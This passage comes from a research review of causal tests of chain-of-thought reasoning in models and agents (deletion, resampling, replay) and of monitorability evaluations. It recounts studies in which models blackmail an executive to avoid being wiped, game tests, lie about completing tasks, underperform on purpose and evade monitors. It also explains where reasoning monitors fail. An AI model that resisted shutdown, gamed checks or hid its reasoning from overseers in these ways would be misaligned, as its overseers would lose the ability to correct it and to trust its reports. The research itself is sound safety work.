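Deleting the first sentence lowers the probability by 0.01, deleting the second lowers it by 0.02, and deleting both lowers it by 0.55. Deleting only one sentence at a time would make both seem decorative, even though together they account for most of the agent's preference.

One solution is to average a sentence's effect with and without the other sentence present. This gives ½ (0.01 + 0.53) = 0.27 for the first sentence and ½ (0.02 + 0.54) = 0.28 for the second, which add up to the full 0.55. This average is called the *Shapley value*, and the TTS applies a similar idea to a step and everything before it. Extending it to every sentence soon becomes impractical, since 20 sentences have more than a million combinations. It is more realistic to delete all the sentences that state the same conclusion, first one at a time and then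 together.

As with the notes in the file-lock study, the redundant information can also sit outside the reasoning, here in the stack trace itself.

### Edits that look foreign

A model may react to an edit because the text is unlike anything it would write. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model spontaneously writes "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus" in the middle of its reasoning. They defend such edits as a stand-in for text that reaches a model from outside, such as a tool's output, a retrieved document or another agent's reasoning. That defense is reasonable for a test of whether an attacker could redirect the agent, but a test of whether the agent's own sentences redirect it should use edited sentences that the agent might have written.

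The position of the text also affects how the model treats it. In a small case study, Hao and colleagues tested three positions for the same instruction to omit an item. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user's request. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to it as part of the assistant's thinking section. The model treated the instruction as its own decision only when it was in the reasoning.

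Text that the model didn't write can bias the result in either direction. The model may ignore a sentence it would have followed if it had written the sentence itself, or odd text may disrupt its behavior regardless of content, as gibberish seems to have done to the robot. Inserting a neutral sentence of similar length helps detect the second problem but not the first. To address the first, researchers can replace the original sentence with one sampled from the model at the same point.

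### Edits that change the mechanism

Kang and colleagues at Brown University argue that a model may rely on a step in ordinary use but stop relying on it once someone has corrupted it. If so, the test would show no effect for a step that normally matters.

In their first experiment, they corrupted one number in the addition problems and checked whether the next result changed to match. It did only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original answer about half the time. People often read results like these as evidence that reasoning is decorative.

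They then examined the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. For one addition step, they recorded the patterns from 20 other problems that had no errors and imposed them on the corrupted problems. This made the model attend to the corrupted text as it normally attends to correct text.

| Attention patterns | Result matched the corrupted number |
|---|---|
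| Model free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Imposed from uncorrupted problems | 73.3% |
| Imposed from other corrupted problems | 14.7% |

The last row, a control, shows that imposing a pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the corrupted number. The model probably detects the error and relies less on the corrupted step. A researcher who saw only the 21.1% would conclude that the model mostly ignores this step, when it may normally depend on it.

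A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Kang and colleagues left the text alone and changed the model's activations at one layer at a time. The result matched the altered number most often when they made the change in layers 5 to 19. Changes in earlier or later layers had less effect. The model may still have been able to detect the problem and adjust after an earlier change, and may have already computed the result before a later one.

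The 73.3% isn't a clean measure of normal reliance either, because imposing attention patterns is an intervention that may have stopped the model from making a check it makes on every problem, with or without an error. The task was also simple enough that the model might not need written steps, and most of the other steps showed a weaker effect. Still, the gap between 21.1% and 73.3% is large enough that if corrupting a sentence has no measured effect, this is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the sentence.

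The opposite mistake is also possible, because an inserted sentence might redirect an agent in a way that its own reasoning never does. Similarly, Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing part of a model's internal state activated a pathway that the model didn't normally use.

Blatant errors are probably the worst edits for this measurement because the model can detect them most easily. Deleting a sentence avoids introducing a contradiction. If a researcher changes a fact, it helps to change it everywhere it appears in the reasoning, so that "lexer" in one sentence doesn't conflict with "parser" in the next. The agent may still notice that the error message names the parser, and the researcher can't edit that message without changing the task.

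## Resampling and replaying an agent from a chosen point

A handwritten edit can confront an agent with a sentence it would never have written. Resampling avoids this by letting the agent write its own alternative. For the sentence "the bug is in the parser", the procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the agent's context and files to the moment just before the sentence.
2. Add the sentence back, let the agent carry on, and record what it does. Repeat this many times.
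3. Restore the same moment, but let the agent write a new sentence in place of the old one and carry on from there. Repeat this many times too.
4. Compare the next action, the later actions and the final outcome between the two sets of runs.

All the text in both sets is on-policy, meaning the model itself sampled it in that context. The agent also keeps reasoning after the sentence, so it can catch a mistake, which a forced-action probe doesn't allow.

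### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned this procedure into a score. In step 3, the new sentence often means the same as the old one, and those runs reveal little about what happens without it. The researchers therefore keep only the runs in which the meaning changed:

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

Here S_i is the original sentence, T_i is its replacement, and ≉ means that the two differ in meaning. A is the outcome when the sentence stays, and A′ is the outcome when the model replaces it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

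D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

Here is a constructed example with 100 runs in each set.

| Runs | Edit the parser | Edit the lexer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Sentence replaced, same meaning (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Sentence replaced, different meaning (40) | 16 | 24 |

With the filter, the share of replacement runs in which the agent edits the parser falls from 70% to 40%. The divergence rises from 0.15 to 0.75, and the total variation distance rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The unfiltered version makes the same comparison as the advantage that Du and colleagues measured, so it also gives a low score to any sentence the model would have written anyway.

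The filter depends on a measure of similarity in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues convert each sentence to a list of numbers and count two sentences as different if their similarity is below the dataset's median. That could fail for an agent, because "the bug is in the parser" and "the bug is in the lexer" look very similar but lead to different edits. The estimate of KL divergence is infinite if the agent reruns the tests in one replacement run but never with the sentence kept, unless the researcher smooths the counts. Total variation stays finite without smoothing.

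The study tested a 14-billion-parameter model on ten competition math problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had the highest importance. When the model had to answer immediately instead, calculations had the largest effect. These results are compatible because a plan can lead to a calculation the model needs, but a forced answer changes only once the model has done that calculation.

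One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for 20, which wrongly counts a leading zero. At sentence 13, it suggested converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion. In a post about the work, Bogdan and Macar warn that people who judge importance by reading the transcript will often miss such sentences.

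### Resilience

Replacing a sentence once may not remove its content. If the agent writes something else at sentence 4 but concludes at sentence 9 that the parser is at fault, the runs with and without the original sentence will end similarly. *Thought Branches*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures this with a score called *resilience*:

1. Resample from the target sentence onward.
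2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the match is close enough, add one to the score and resample from the matching sentence.
4. Stop when no close match appears or the score reaches a preset limit.

If the parser claim returns at sentence 9 in the first resample, returns at sentence 15 in the second, and is absent from the third, its resilience is 2.

The paper then computes a stricter importance score from the runs in which the content never returns:

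importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Agents tend to restate their plans, so to keep a plan out of the run, the researcher would have to continue the search across later turns, including any notes the agent writes to files.

However, the stricter score can exaggerate the effect of plans. A run that never mentions editing the parser is unlikely to edit it, regardless of the original sentence's effect. Some of the difference therefore comes from keeping the plan out of all later text, which is a much larger intervention than removing one sentence.

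### Self-preservation and blackmail

In the main experiment in *Thought Branches*, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." To test whether such sentences cause the blackmail, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 continuations per sentence.

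Self-preservation sentences were the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four resamples. Their importance was only about 0.001–0.003 on the stricter score, which is measured while keeping the removed content from returning. By the general bound TV ≤ √(D_KL / 2), removing such a sentence shifted the outcome probabilities by less than four percentage points on average. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. The simpler importance score was about the same for every kind of sentence, so only the stricter score distinguished them.

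This is good evidence that the stated wish to survive had little effect as text, but much weaker evidence that the models had no such motive. The emails about the wipe stay in the context after the sentence disappears, as does the instruction for the assistant to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A model could respond to both without writing that it wants to survive. The researchers call the result a null finding and caution that text-based tests may not reflect the model's internal state.

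### Handwritten and resampled insertions

The same paper compares ways of adding a sentence that might discourage blackmail, such as one that expresses doubt or raises an ethical concern. The researchers wrote some sentences by hand and took others from a different model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they sampled many next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

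The three off-policy methods usually had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar when the researchers inserted sentences at random points instead of the most important ones.

The table shows what happened immediately after the insertion, in the blackmail scenario and on math problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

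| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Math: no effect | Math: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, all four methods changed the immediate plan at similar rates. Resampled sentences still affected the outcome more, so the difference must come from the kind of change they caused or how long it lasted. On math problems, models ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones, so on-policy text doesn't always have a stronger effect.

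The sentences also differed in how well they fitted the context. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", responded to a specific idea the model had just raised. Handwritten sentences that respond to the same idea would be a better control.

### Influences that no sentence mentions

Resampling can also trace the effect of information that the reasoning never mentions. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, a model answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts included a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favored a wrong option. The researchers chose 40 traces in which the model picked the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They added the first part of each trace to a prompt without the hint and ran 100 continuations, then repeated this with longer and longer parts.

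The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted part got longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hidden influence slightly changes many choices. No single sentence would then look like a redirect, though the text as a whole changes the answer. They also found that the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint.

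Effects this small can be measured with less compute by averaging across similar sentences. For a test of how Qwen3-8B screens résumés, the researchers generated 500 traces for each résumé and candidate name but resampled only once from each sentence. One resample gives almost no information about an individual sentence, so they grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Sentences reminding the model that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by an average of 7.5 percentage points.

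### Restoring a whole agent

With an agent, the researcher also has to restore the environment. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust inventory. Its software starts from the beginning, repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original exactly. It then replaces one action and lets the same agent continue five times.

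Canale and Soulis compare these runs with a placebo, in which they reinsert the agent's original action and again let the agent continue five times. The placebo measures how often the agent succeeds on a second try, including any effect of restarting it. They kept 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, in which the agent rarely recovered on its own (3.5% of placebo runs succeeded). They had 13 models choose replacement actions, and the best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. One action can therefore change the outcome of a long run, although these experiments replaced actions rather than reasoning.

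### Pivotal turns

*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in the household simulator ALFWorld, where a program with full knowledge of the environment can compute the shortest route to the goal. It defines a turn as *pivotal* if the agent's action makes that route longer or makes the task impossible. Three Qwen3 models failed 262 tasks in total, and 155 of those runs contained a pivotal turn. The first pivotal turn typically came at turn 8–12 out of 30.

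The researchers then replayed the 72 such failures of Qwen3-8B, changing what happened at or after the first pivotal turn.

| Change | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 3.8–13.0% |
| Agent writes a new response at the pivotal turn | 6.9% | 2.4–12.2% |
| Correct action forced at the pivotal turn | 59.0% | 48.3–69.8% |
| Correct action forced at one random later turn | 17.2% | 8.3–27.5% |
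| Mistake kept, correct action forced at the next two turns | 58.3% | 47.6–69.1% |

The random-turn figure covers only the 51 runs in which the chosen turn came after the pivotal one.

Fresh reasoning didn't help because the agent almost always made the same mistake again. The median probability of the mistaken action was 0.999. Suppose the mistake leads to success 8.2% of the time and the correct action 59.0% of the time. Even if the agent took the correct action whenever it avoided the mistake, resampling would give

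0.999 × 8.2% + 0.001 × 59.0% ≈ 8.3%

The choice of action at that turn matters a great deal, but the agent almost never makes the better choice when resampled. Counterfactual importance would miss such a turn, since 100 resamples would have only about a 10% chance of including a different action. A null result from resampling shows that the agent's usual alternatives lead to similar outcomes. To find out whether a different choice would have mattered, a researcher has to force one, even though that makes the test off-policy.

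Leaving a pivotal mistake in place and correcting the next two turns worked about as well as preventing the mistake. The agent could usually still finish the task, but it rarely recovered by itself.

Forcing an action may help partly by giving the agent information rather than by improving its judgment. The program has access to every object's location, so its "correct" action can lead the agent straight to an egg it would otherwise have to search for. By the same standard, a sensible look in the wrong cupboard could count as a mistake. But without the program's help, the agents that He and colleagues trained to recover did so about nine times as often as the original model, so at least some of these situations didn't require hidden knowledge.

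Training can also make a mistake much less likely without making the correct action likely. Standard training lowered the median probability of the original mistake from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the correct action still had a probability below 1% at every pivotal turn. The agent had mostly swapped one wrong action for another, which a study that counted only changed actions would record as a large redirect.

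### Three designs for replaying a run

Other researchers have replayed runs to find which step caused a failure, using quite different replacements.

| | *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* | *CausalFlow* | *Causal Agent Replay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | One assistant message becomes "Acknowledged" | One step becomes a model-written correction | The same model redraws one step |
| What follows | New assistant replies to the recorded user messages | New later steps, or a model's prediction of the outcome | New versions of all later steps |
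| Measure | Change in the final score | Whether any of up to three corrections succeeds | Change in the rate of bad outcomes |
| Tested on | 237 conversations with poor results | 1,299 failed runs | Synthetic models with known causes |

Li, Fu and colleagues (2027), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit. They chose cases where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, replacing at least one earlier assistant message improved the result, though most individual replacements changed nothing. An assistant's earlier messages can therefore worsen its later performance. The replayed users can't react to the new replies, so the experiment leaves out any effect the replacements would have had by changing what users said next.

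*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) found a successful correction for 42.7% of failures. But the model that wrote the corrections had the right answer, and removing that answer lowered the repair rate on one set of search questions by 21 percentage points. Some corrections may have worked by giving the agent information it didn't have. For web searches, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded, so those repairs aren't direct evidence of what the agent would do.

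Both headline figures count a run if any one of several attempts works, which makes chance successes more likely. If an agent would succeed in 15% of reruns with nothing changed, at least one of three useless corrections to a step would appear to work 39% of the time, and at least one of six useless edits to a conversation would appear to work 62% of the time. Li and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which reduces this problem, and found on a subset of conversations that edits helped more than unedited replays. The average effect relative to unedited replays is more informative than the share of runs with at least one successful edit.

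*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids the problem of outside information by redrawing each step from the same model. However, redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Consider a support agent that looks up an order, decides to obey a malicious message asking for a refund, and then issues the refund. Redrawing the lookup may prevent the refund only because the agent then makes the decision again.

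Shah blames the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome. In this example, that step is the decision to issue the refund, since issuing it only carries out the decision. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, but it concerns the outcome of a whole run, unlike the commitment point within one reasoning block. Without enough runs to detect the effect at later steps, the rule will pick a step that is too early. It would also miss a mistake that the agent repeats 99.9% of the time when the turn is resampled.

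All three replace whole messages or steps, so none can separate the effect of an agent's reasoning from that of its action.

### The cost of resampling

The number of tokens an agent has to write is roughly

points × continuations per point × remaining turns × tokens per turn

The math traces of Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If the average continuation is half as long as the trace, sampling 100 continuations from every sentence takes about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the length of the original trace.

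Agents can cost far more. The table assumes a 40-turn task with ten sentences and 500 written tokens per turn.

| Plan | Points | Continuations per point | Turns in each | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence, to the end of the task | 400 | 50 | 20 on average | 200 million |
| Start of every turn, to the end | 40 | 50 | 20 on average | 20 million |
| Five chosen sentences, kept and replaced | 5 | 100 | 5 | 1.25 million |

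The first two plans need only one set of runs per point, because the runs that keep one sentence are also the runs that replace the next. The figures exclude the tokens the model reads. If its context averages 20,000 tokens, the first plan requires reading 8 billion tokens, although caching can make much of that cheaper.

A researcher can save more computation by generating only the replacement sentences at first, discarding those that mean the same as the original, and continuing the run from the rest. If 40% of replacements differ in meaning, 50 useful runs require about 125 short samples. At a typical pivotal turn, only one response in a thousand differs, so 50 useful runs would require about 50,000 samples, and it makes more sense to force an alternative.

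### Environments that cannot be restored

A researcher can't unsend an email, and a live website may have changed since the original run. Shah excludes real tools with side effects and uses simulated ones instead. For coding agents, copying the files and the software environment is usually enough to restore the chosen point. Repeating the recorded actions works when the environment always responds the same way, as in ALFWorld, where replays reproduced the recorded outcome in all 420 runs.

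Recorded tool results are a poor substitute for the real environment once the replayed agent does something new. If the original agent never opened the lexer, there is no recorded result to return when the replayed agent opens it. A language model could generate one, but the experiment's results would then partly depend on what that model made up. When no faithful copy of the environment exists, the safest option is to resample only the next action and stop before executing it. This can detect an immediate redirect but can't show whether it would have lasted.

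### Effects that fade or grow

The size of an effect depends on when the researcher measures it. In the running example, the effect of a deleted sentence can fade once a failing test sends the agent back to the parser, while the effect of a note can grow. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), a step can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent chooses to do at a later step.

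In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) removed one retrieved document at a time from a search agent's run, reran the search from that point, and measured the next query, the final answer and the number of turns separately. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful document didn't mention the party, but it named the governor, Linda Lingle, and the agent needed that name for its next search.

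Removing about 36% of the documents the agent read hurt the search, even though those documents didn't help a model answer the question directly. That share may be too high, since the researchers combined three measures into one score and small chance differences between runs could be enough to put a document in this group. But measuring the three separately is worth copying in studies of reasoning.

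To find out how the reasoning affects later turns, the researcher can also keep the replacement reasoning in the context but force the original action and return its original result. If later turns still differ by more than the noise floor, the agent is using the reasoning as a note in those turns. If the difference disappears, the reasoning probably influenced the task only through the action it led to.

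## What the measurements mean for monitoring an agent's reasoning

An overseer of a deployed agent usually has one transcript and no way to replay it. Edits and resampling test whether reasoning changed an action, but the overseer wants to know whether the agent is, for example, cheating on its tests or misreporting its work. Influencing the action is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning text to reveal this.

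### Influence and informativeness

Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a coding agent is gaming its tests by making them pass without fixing the bug. The table gives a made-up example of each combination.

| | The text reveals the gaming | The text does not reveal the gaming |
|---|---|---|
| **The text influences the action** | The agent could go either way. It writes "I'll just return the values the tests expect" and does so. With that sentence deleted, it usually fixes the bug. | The agent needs several lines of notes to work out which values the tests expect. The notes read like ordinary debugging. |
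| **The text does not influence the action** | The agent writes the same admission, but it would have returned those values anyway. | The agent writes "Now I'll implement the fix" and returns the expected values, as it would have done without writing anything. |

An admission in the reasoning lets the overseer catch the agent even if it has no effect on what the agent does. A late announcement can also be useful if it comes before the action. The grid-world agent of Okcu and colleagues usually announced its move well after the choice had settled, but still before making it. A stated motive is a good reason to look more closely at a transcript even when resampling shows that the motive had little effect, as with the wish to survive in the blackmail scenario.

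Reasoning text that influences a model's answer but omits information the answer depends on is a bigger problem, and there is now good evidence that this happens. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. If a model were correct 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, then at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of its original correct diagnoses would have depended on that fact.

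For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a record of a query about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The model needed to reason in these cases, because without reasoning it gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time.

The researchers then took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt, and made the model answer from the old reasoning. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. So most of the influence seems to have passed through the reasoning text, though a reader would not have found it there. Knowing the patient's sex probably changed what the model wrote about the other evidence, much as hidden hints did in *Thought Branches*.

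The study covers harmless facts and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and it tested this route through the text for only two facts. But it shows that reasoning can have a large causal effect on an answer without disclosing what shaped that answer.

### Why some reasoning has to be written down

The best argument for expecting useful reasoning text is that the transformer architecture requires any long enough chain of dependent steps to pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues also claim that people can understand this text by default, because models learn to write from human language. This second claim depends on training, and they warn that much more reinforcement learning could make it less true.

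In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) express the architectural claim as a number, *opaque serial depth*, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read. To calculate it, they break the network into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path. Parallel operations don't add to the depth, so summing four numbers has a depth of two, with one step to add both pairs and another to add the results.

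Their small worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, sums four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and sums four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives a depth of at most 4,490 steps for the one-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its depth limit is only about 2.6 times as high. That limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context, so doubling the context adds 20 steps.

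Other architectures could allow far more hidden computation. In the table, L is the number of layers and D is the size of the model's activations.

| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | Without limit |

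These figures are upper bounds on simple arithmetic operations, not steps of thought, so an overseer can't tell from a depth of 11,662 whether an agent could plan a theft without writing anything down. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes that companies regularly report it with outside verification.

The result also depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma, which refines a whole block of text over many passes, has 28.6 times the opaque serial depth of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can't read the intermediate passes, and 1.1 times if they can. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a rule that decides such cases before training starts, based on the architecture and training recipe. By design, ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't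 change the result, so the measure won't detect a loss of readability if a model's language gradually drifts during that training.

The issue became practical in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported that part of OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", which runs some of the same layers repeatedly. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that this adds limited depth, because no hidden state builds up over a whole trajectory and OpenAI probably kept the number of loops low. But *Astra is hard to monitor* says the model is much better than its predecessor at working without written reasoning. With each such improvement, the necessity argument covers fewer tasks.

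### Easy actions inside hard tasks

A long task contains many easy actions. An agent may need thousands of reasoning tokens to find a bug, but it can write "all tests pass" after a test has failed without using any. The necessity argument applies to the computation behind a particular action, so the difficulty of the whole task is a poor guide to whether the reasoning text will show any sign of that action.

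Bürger and colleagues distinguish four levels of necessity. The constructed examples below involve a coding agent whose user has remarked that the parser was always flaky. The overseer wants to know whether the remark influenced the agent.

| Level | What the agent needs written reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The agent opens the parser at once because of the remark. |
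| 1 | The task, but not the monitored influence | The agent reasons its way to two suspects, and the remark tips the final choice. |
| 2 | The monitored influence, which it can't separate from the rest | The remark slightly changes how the agent reads each piece of evidence. |
| 3 | Many consecutive steps mainly about the monitored influence | The agent has to work out at length which past failures the remark could explain. |

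The researchers found monitoring failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. They expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3 with enough consecutive steps, but they did not test this. In an earlier experiment they cite, which probably reached level 3, monitors performed almost perfectly. An overseer should therefore ask how much reasoning the misbehavior itself would take.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. The researchers gave agents tasks that were impossible because tools failed or information was missing, then checked whether a monitor could tell when an agent lied about finishing. Some of these lies left no sign in the reasoning. The researchers suggest that lying was too easy to require reasoning. In their other tests of harmful outcomes, the only misses by the monitor that they found seemed to come from wrong labels.

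Easy actions, such as deleting a database, can do great harm. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do.

A plan that is hard as a whole may consist of easy steps. Once half the work is in the files, the next command may be obvious from them. An agent can also keep intermediate results in files, commands and messages, as the file-lock agents did with the short notes they wrote outside their reasoning blocks. The necessity argument still applies to such a plan, but the text it predicts could be spread over many turns and places, so an overseer who reads only the reasoning blocks might miss it.

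### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments, to measure how well a monitor can predict particular properties of a model's behavior. The monitor is another language model, usually GPT-5 Thinking.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | Example | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the input and measure how the behavior changes | Add a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case | Whether the added text influenced the answer |
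| Process | Choose problems with few routes to the answer, listed by experts | Find a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels | Whether the model used one of the listed routes, such as the Lorentz factor |
| Outcome-property | Choose tasks in which the result reveals the property | Set a coding task that no honest solution should pass | Whether the agent gamed the tests |

The score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches (the true positive rate, or TPR) by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone (the true negative rate, or TNR):

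g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that catches 80% of gaming agents and clears 98% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784.

The score doesn't depend on how common gaming is, which makes it easier to compare models that game their tests at different rates. But an overseer has to consider how common gaming is when interpreting a flag. If 20 of 1,000 agents game their tests, this monitor, which scores 0.784, correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags about 20 honest agents, so fewer than half of its flags are right. If 500 of the 1,000 game their tests, the score is the same, but about 98% of its flags are right.

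Intervention tests need a different formula because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Suppose a model guessing among four options picks each one 25% of the time. When given a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The hint accounts for at least (85 − 25) / 85 = 71% of those answers. A monitor that attributes at least 71% of them to the hint gets the full sensitivity score, and one that attributes fewer gets a proportionally lower score. The researchers multiply that score by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint.

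This standard is lenient. In the example, the model followed the hint in 80 / 85 = 94% of those answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of them and still get a perfect score.

### What monitors gain from reading the reasoning

Guan and colleagues compared monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than those given only the actions and answers, and those given everything generally did best. Extra computation also improved a weaker monitor more when it had access to the reasoning.

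Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes how a developer can therefore make a system easier to monitor by running a smaller model with more reasoning instead of a large model with little. This brings a small loss of ability and a larger increase in computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, also helped the monitor. The reasoning the model wrote before replying gave the monitor more information than the reply alone. The models that Hao and colleagues questioned often gave false explanations for their answers, so it makes sense to read the new reasoning as well as the reply.

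Monitorability varied between tests and models, and was very low on a test of whether a model's moral judgment shifted to agree with the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score among the tested models when monitors read its reasoning, but a relatively high one when they saw only its actions and answers. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so the reasoning of other OpenAI models may have been easier for them to read.

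The researchers also scored two OpenAI models during reinforcement learning. Monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a notable drop midway through GPT-5.1 Codex Max's training. Changes in monitorability largely followed changes in how much reasoning the models wrote. Two training runs can't rule out a decline at larger scale. According to OpenAI's later safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, such models could evade OpenAI's monitors when the company instructed them to, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

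None of these results measures whether reasoning redirects the agent. The intervention tests change the input, such as a hint in the prompt, and let the model write its own reasoning. If the answer changes and the reasoning mentions the hint, the test shows that the hint influenced the answer and that the influence was disclosed. But the hint could have acted directly from the prompt, with the reasoning only reporting its influence. To find out whether the reasoning itself changed the answer, a researcher would have to hold the reasoning fixed while changing the hint, as Bürger and colleagues did with patients' records, or change the reasoning while keeping the hint.

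### Problems with the tests

Even if a hint does nothing, chance will put about half of the measured effects above zero. The original method kept every effect above zero, so a monitor was expected to attribute some answers to a hint that had nothing to do with them.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, when they released part of the suite in April. They use 60% of the 30 responses in each condition to check whether the effect is larger than 1.96 standard errors, and calculate the score from the rest, so a lucky result in the check can't inflate the score. The correction removed an apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run. By then the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor had little left to detect.

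The stricter filter leaves fewer usable problems. When outside researchers ran hint tests on three DeepSeek models, only 3–5% of 500 competition math problems passed it on average. The problems that pass also differ from model to model, so a difference in scores between models may come from the problems rather than the reasoning.

Some of the "impossible" coding tasks have honest solutions. The suite sets each length limit by dividing the length of a reference solution by a random factor, but programmers often write reference solutions to be readable rather than short. On one task with a limit of 96 characters, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct solution in 93. The test would label this solution as cheating, so a monitor that correctly cleared the agent would lose points.

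Absurd limits cause a different problem, because people could reasonably disagree about whether raising them is cheating. Given a limit of 20 characters, the same model treated it as a mistake, raised it in the test file and wrote a working solution. When the researchers counted only clear cases, scores on the length tasks rose by about 17 percentage points.

The April release came before these objections and doesn't resolve them. The larger objection is that only the outcome-property tests check for harmful actions. A model that reliably mentions hints and theorems might be less likely to mention that it is gaming a test, and the reverse could also be true. OpenAI acknowledges that it is unclear how well tests of harmless behavior predict failures in real use.

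Other developers have started to use the method. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests.

### Training models to be easier to monitor

Developers could try to improve monitorability directly. Rewarding a model when a monitor reads it correctly carries a risk, because the model might learn to satisfy that monitor in particular. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use no monitor at all. They have the model write several reasoning blocks and outputs for the same prompt, and reward a block when its own output is more probable after it than after the others:

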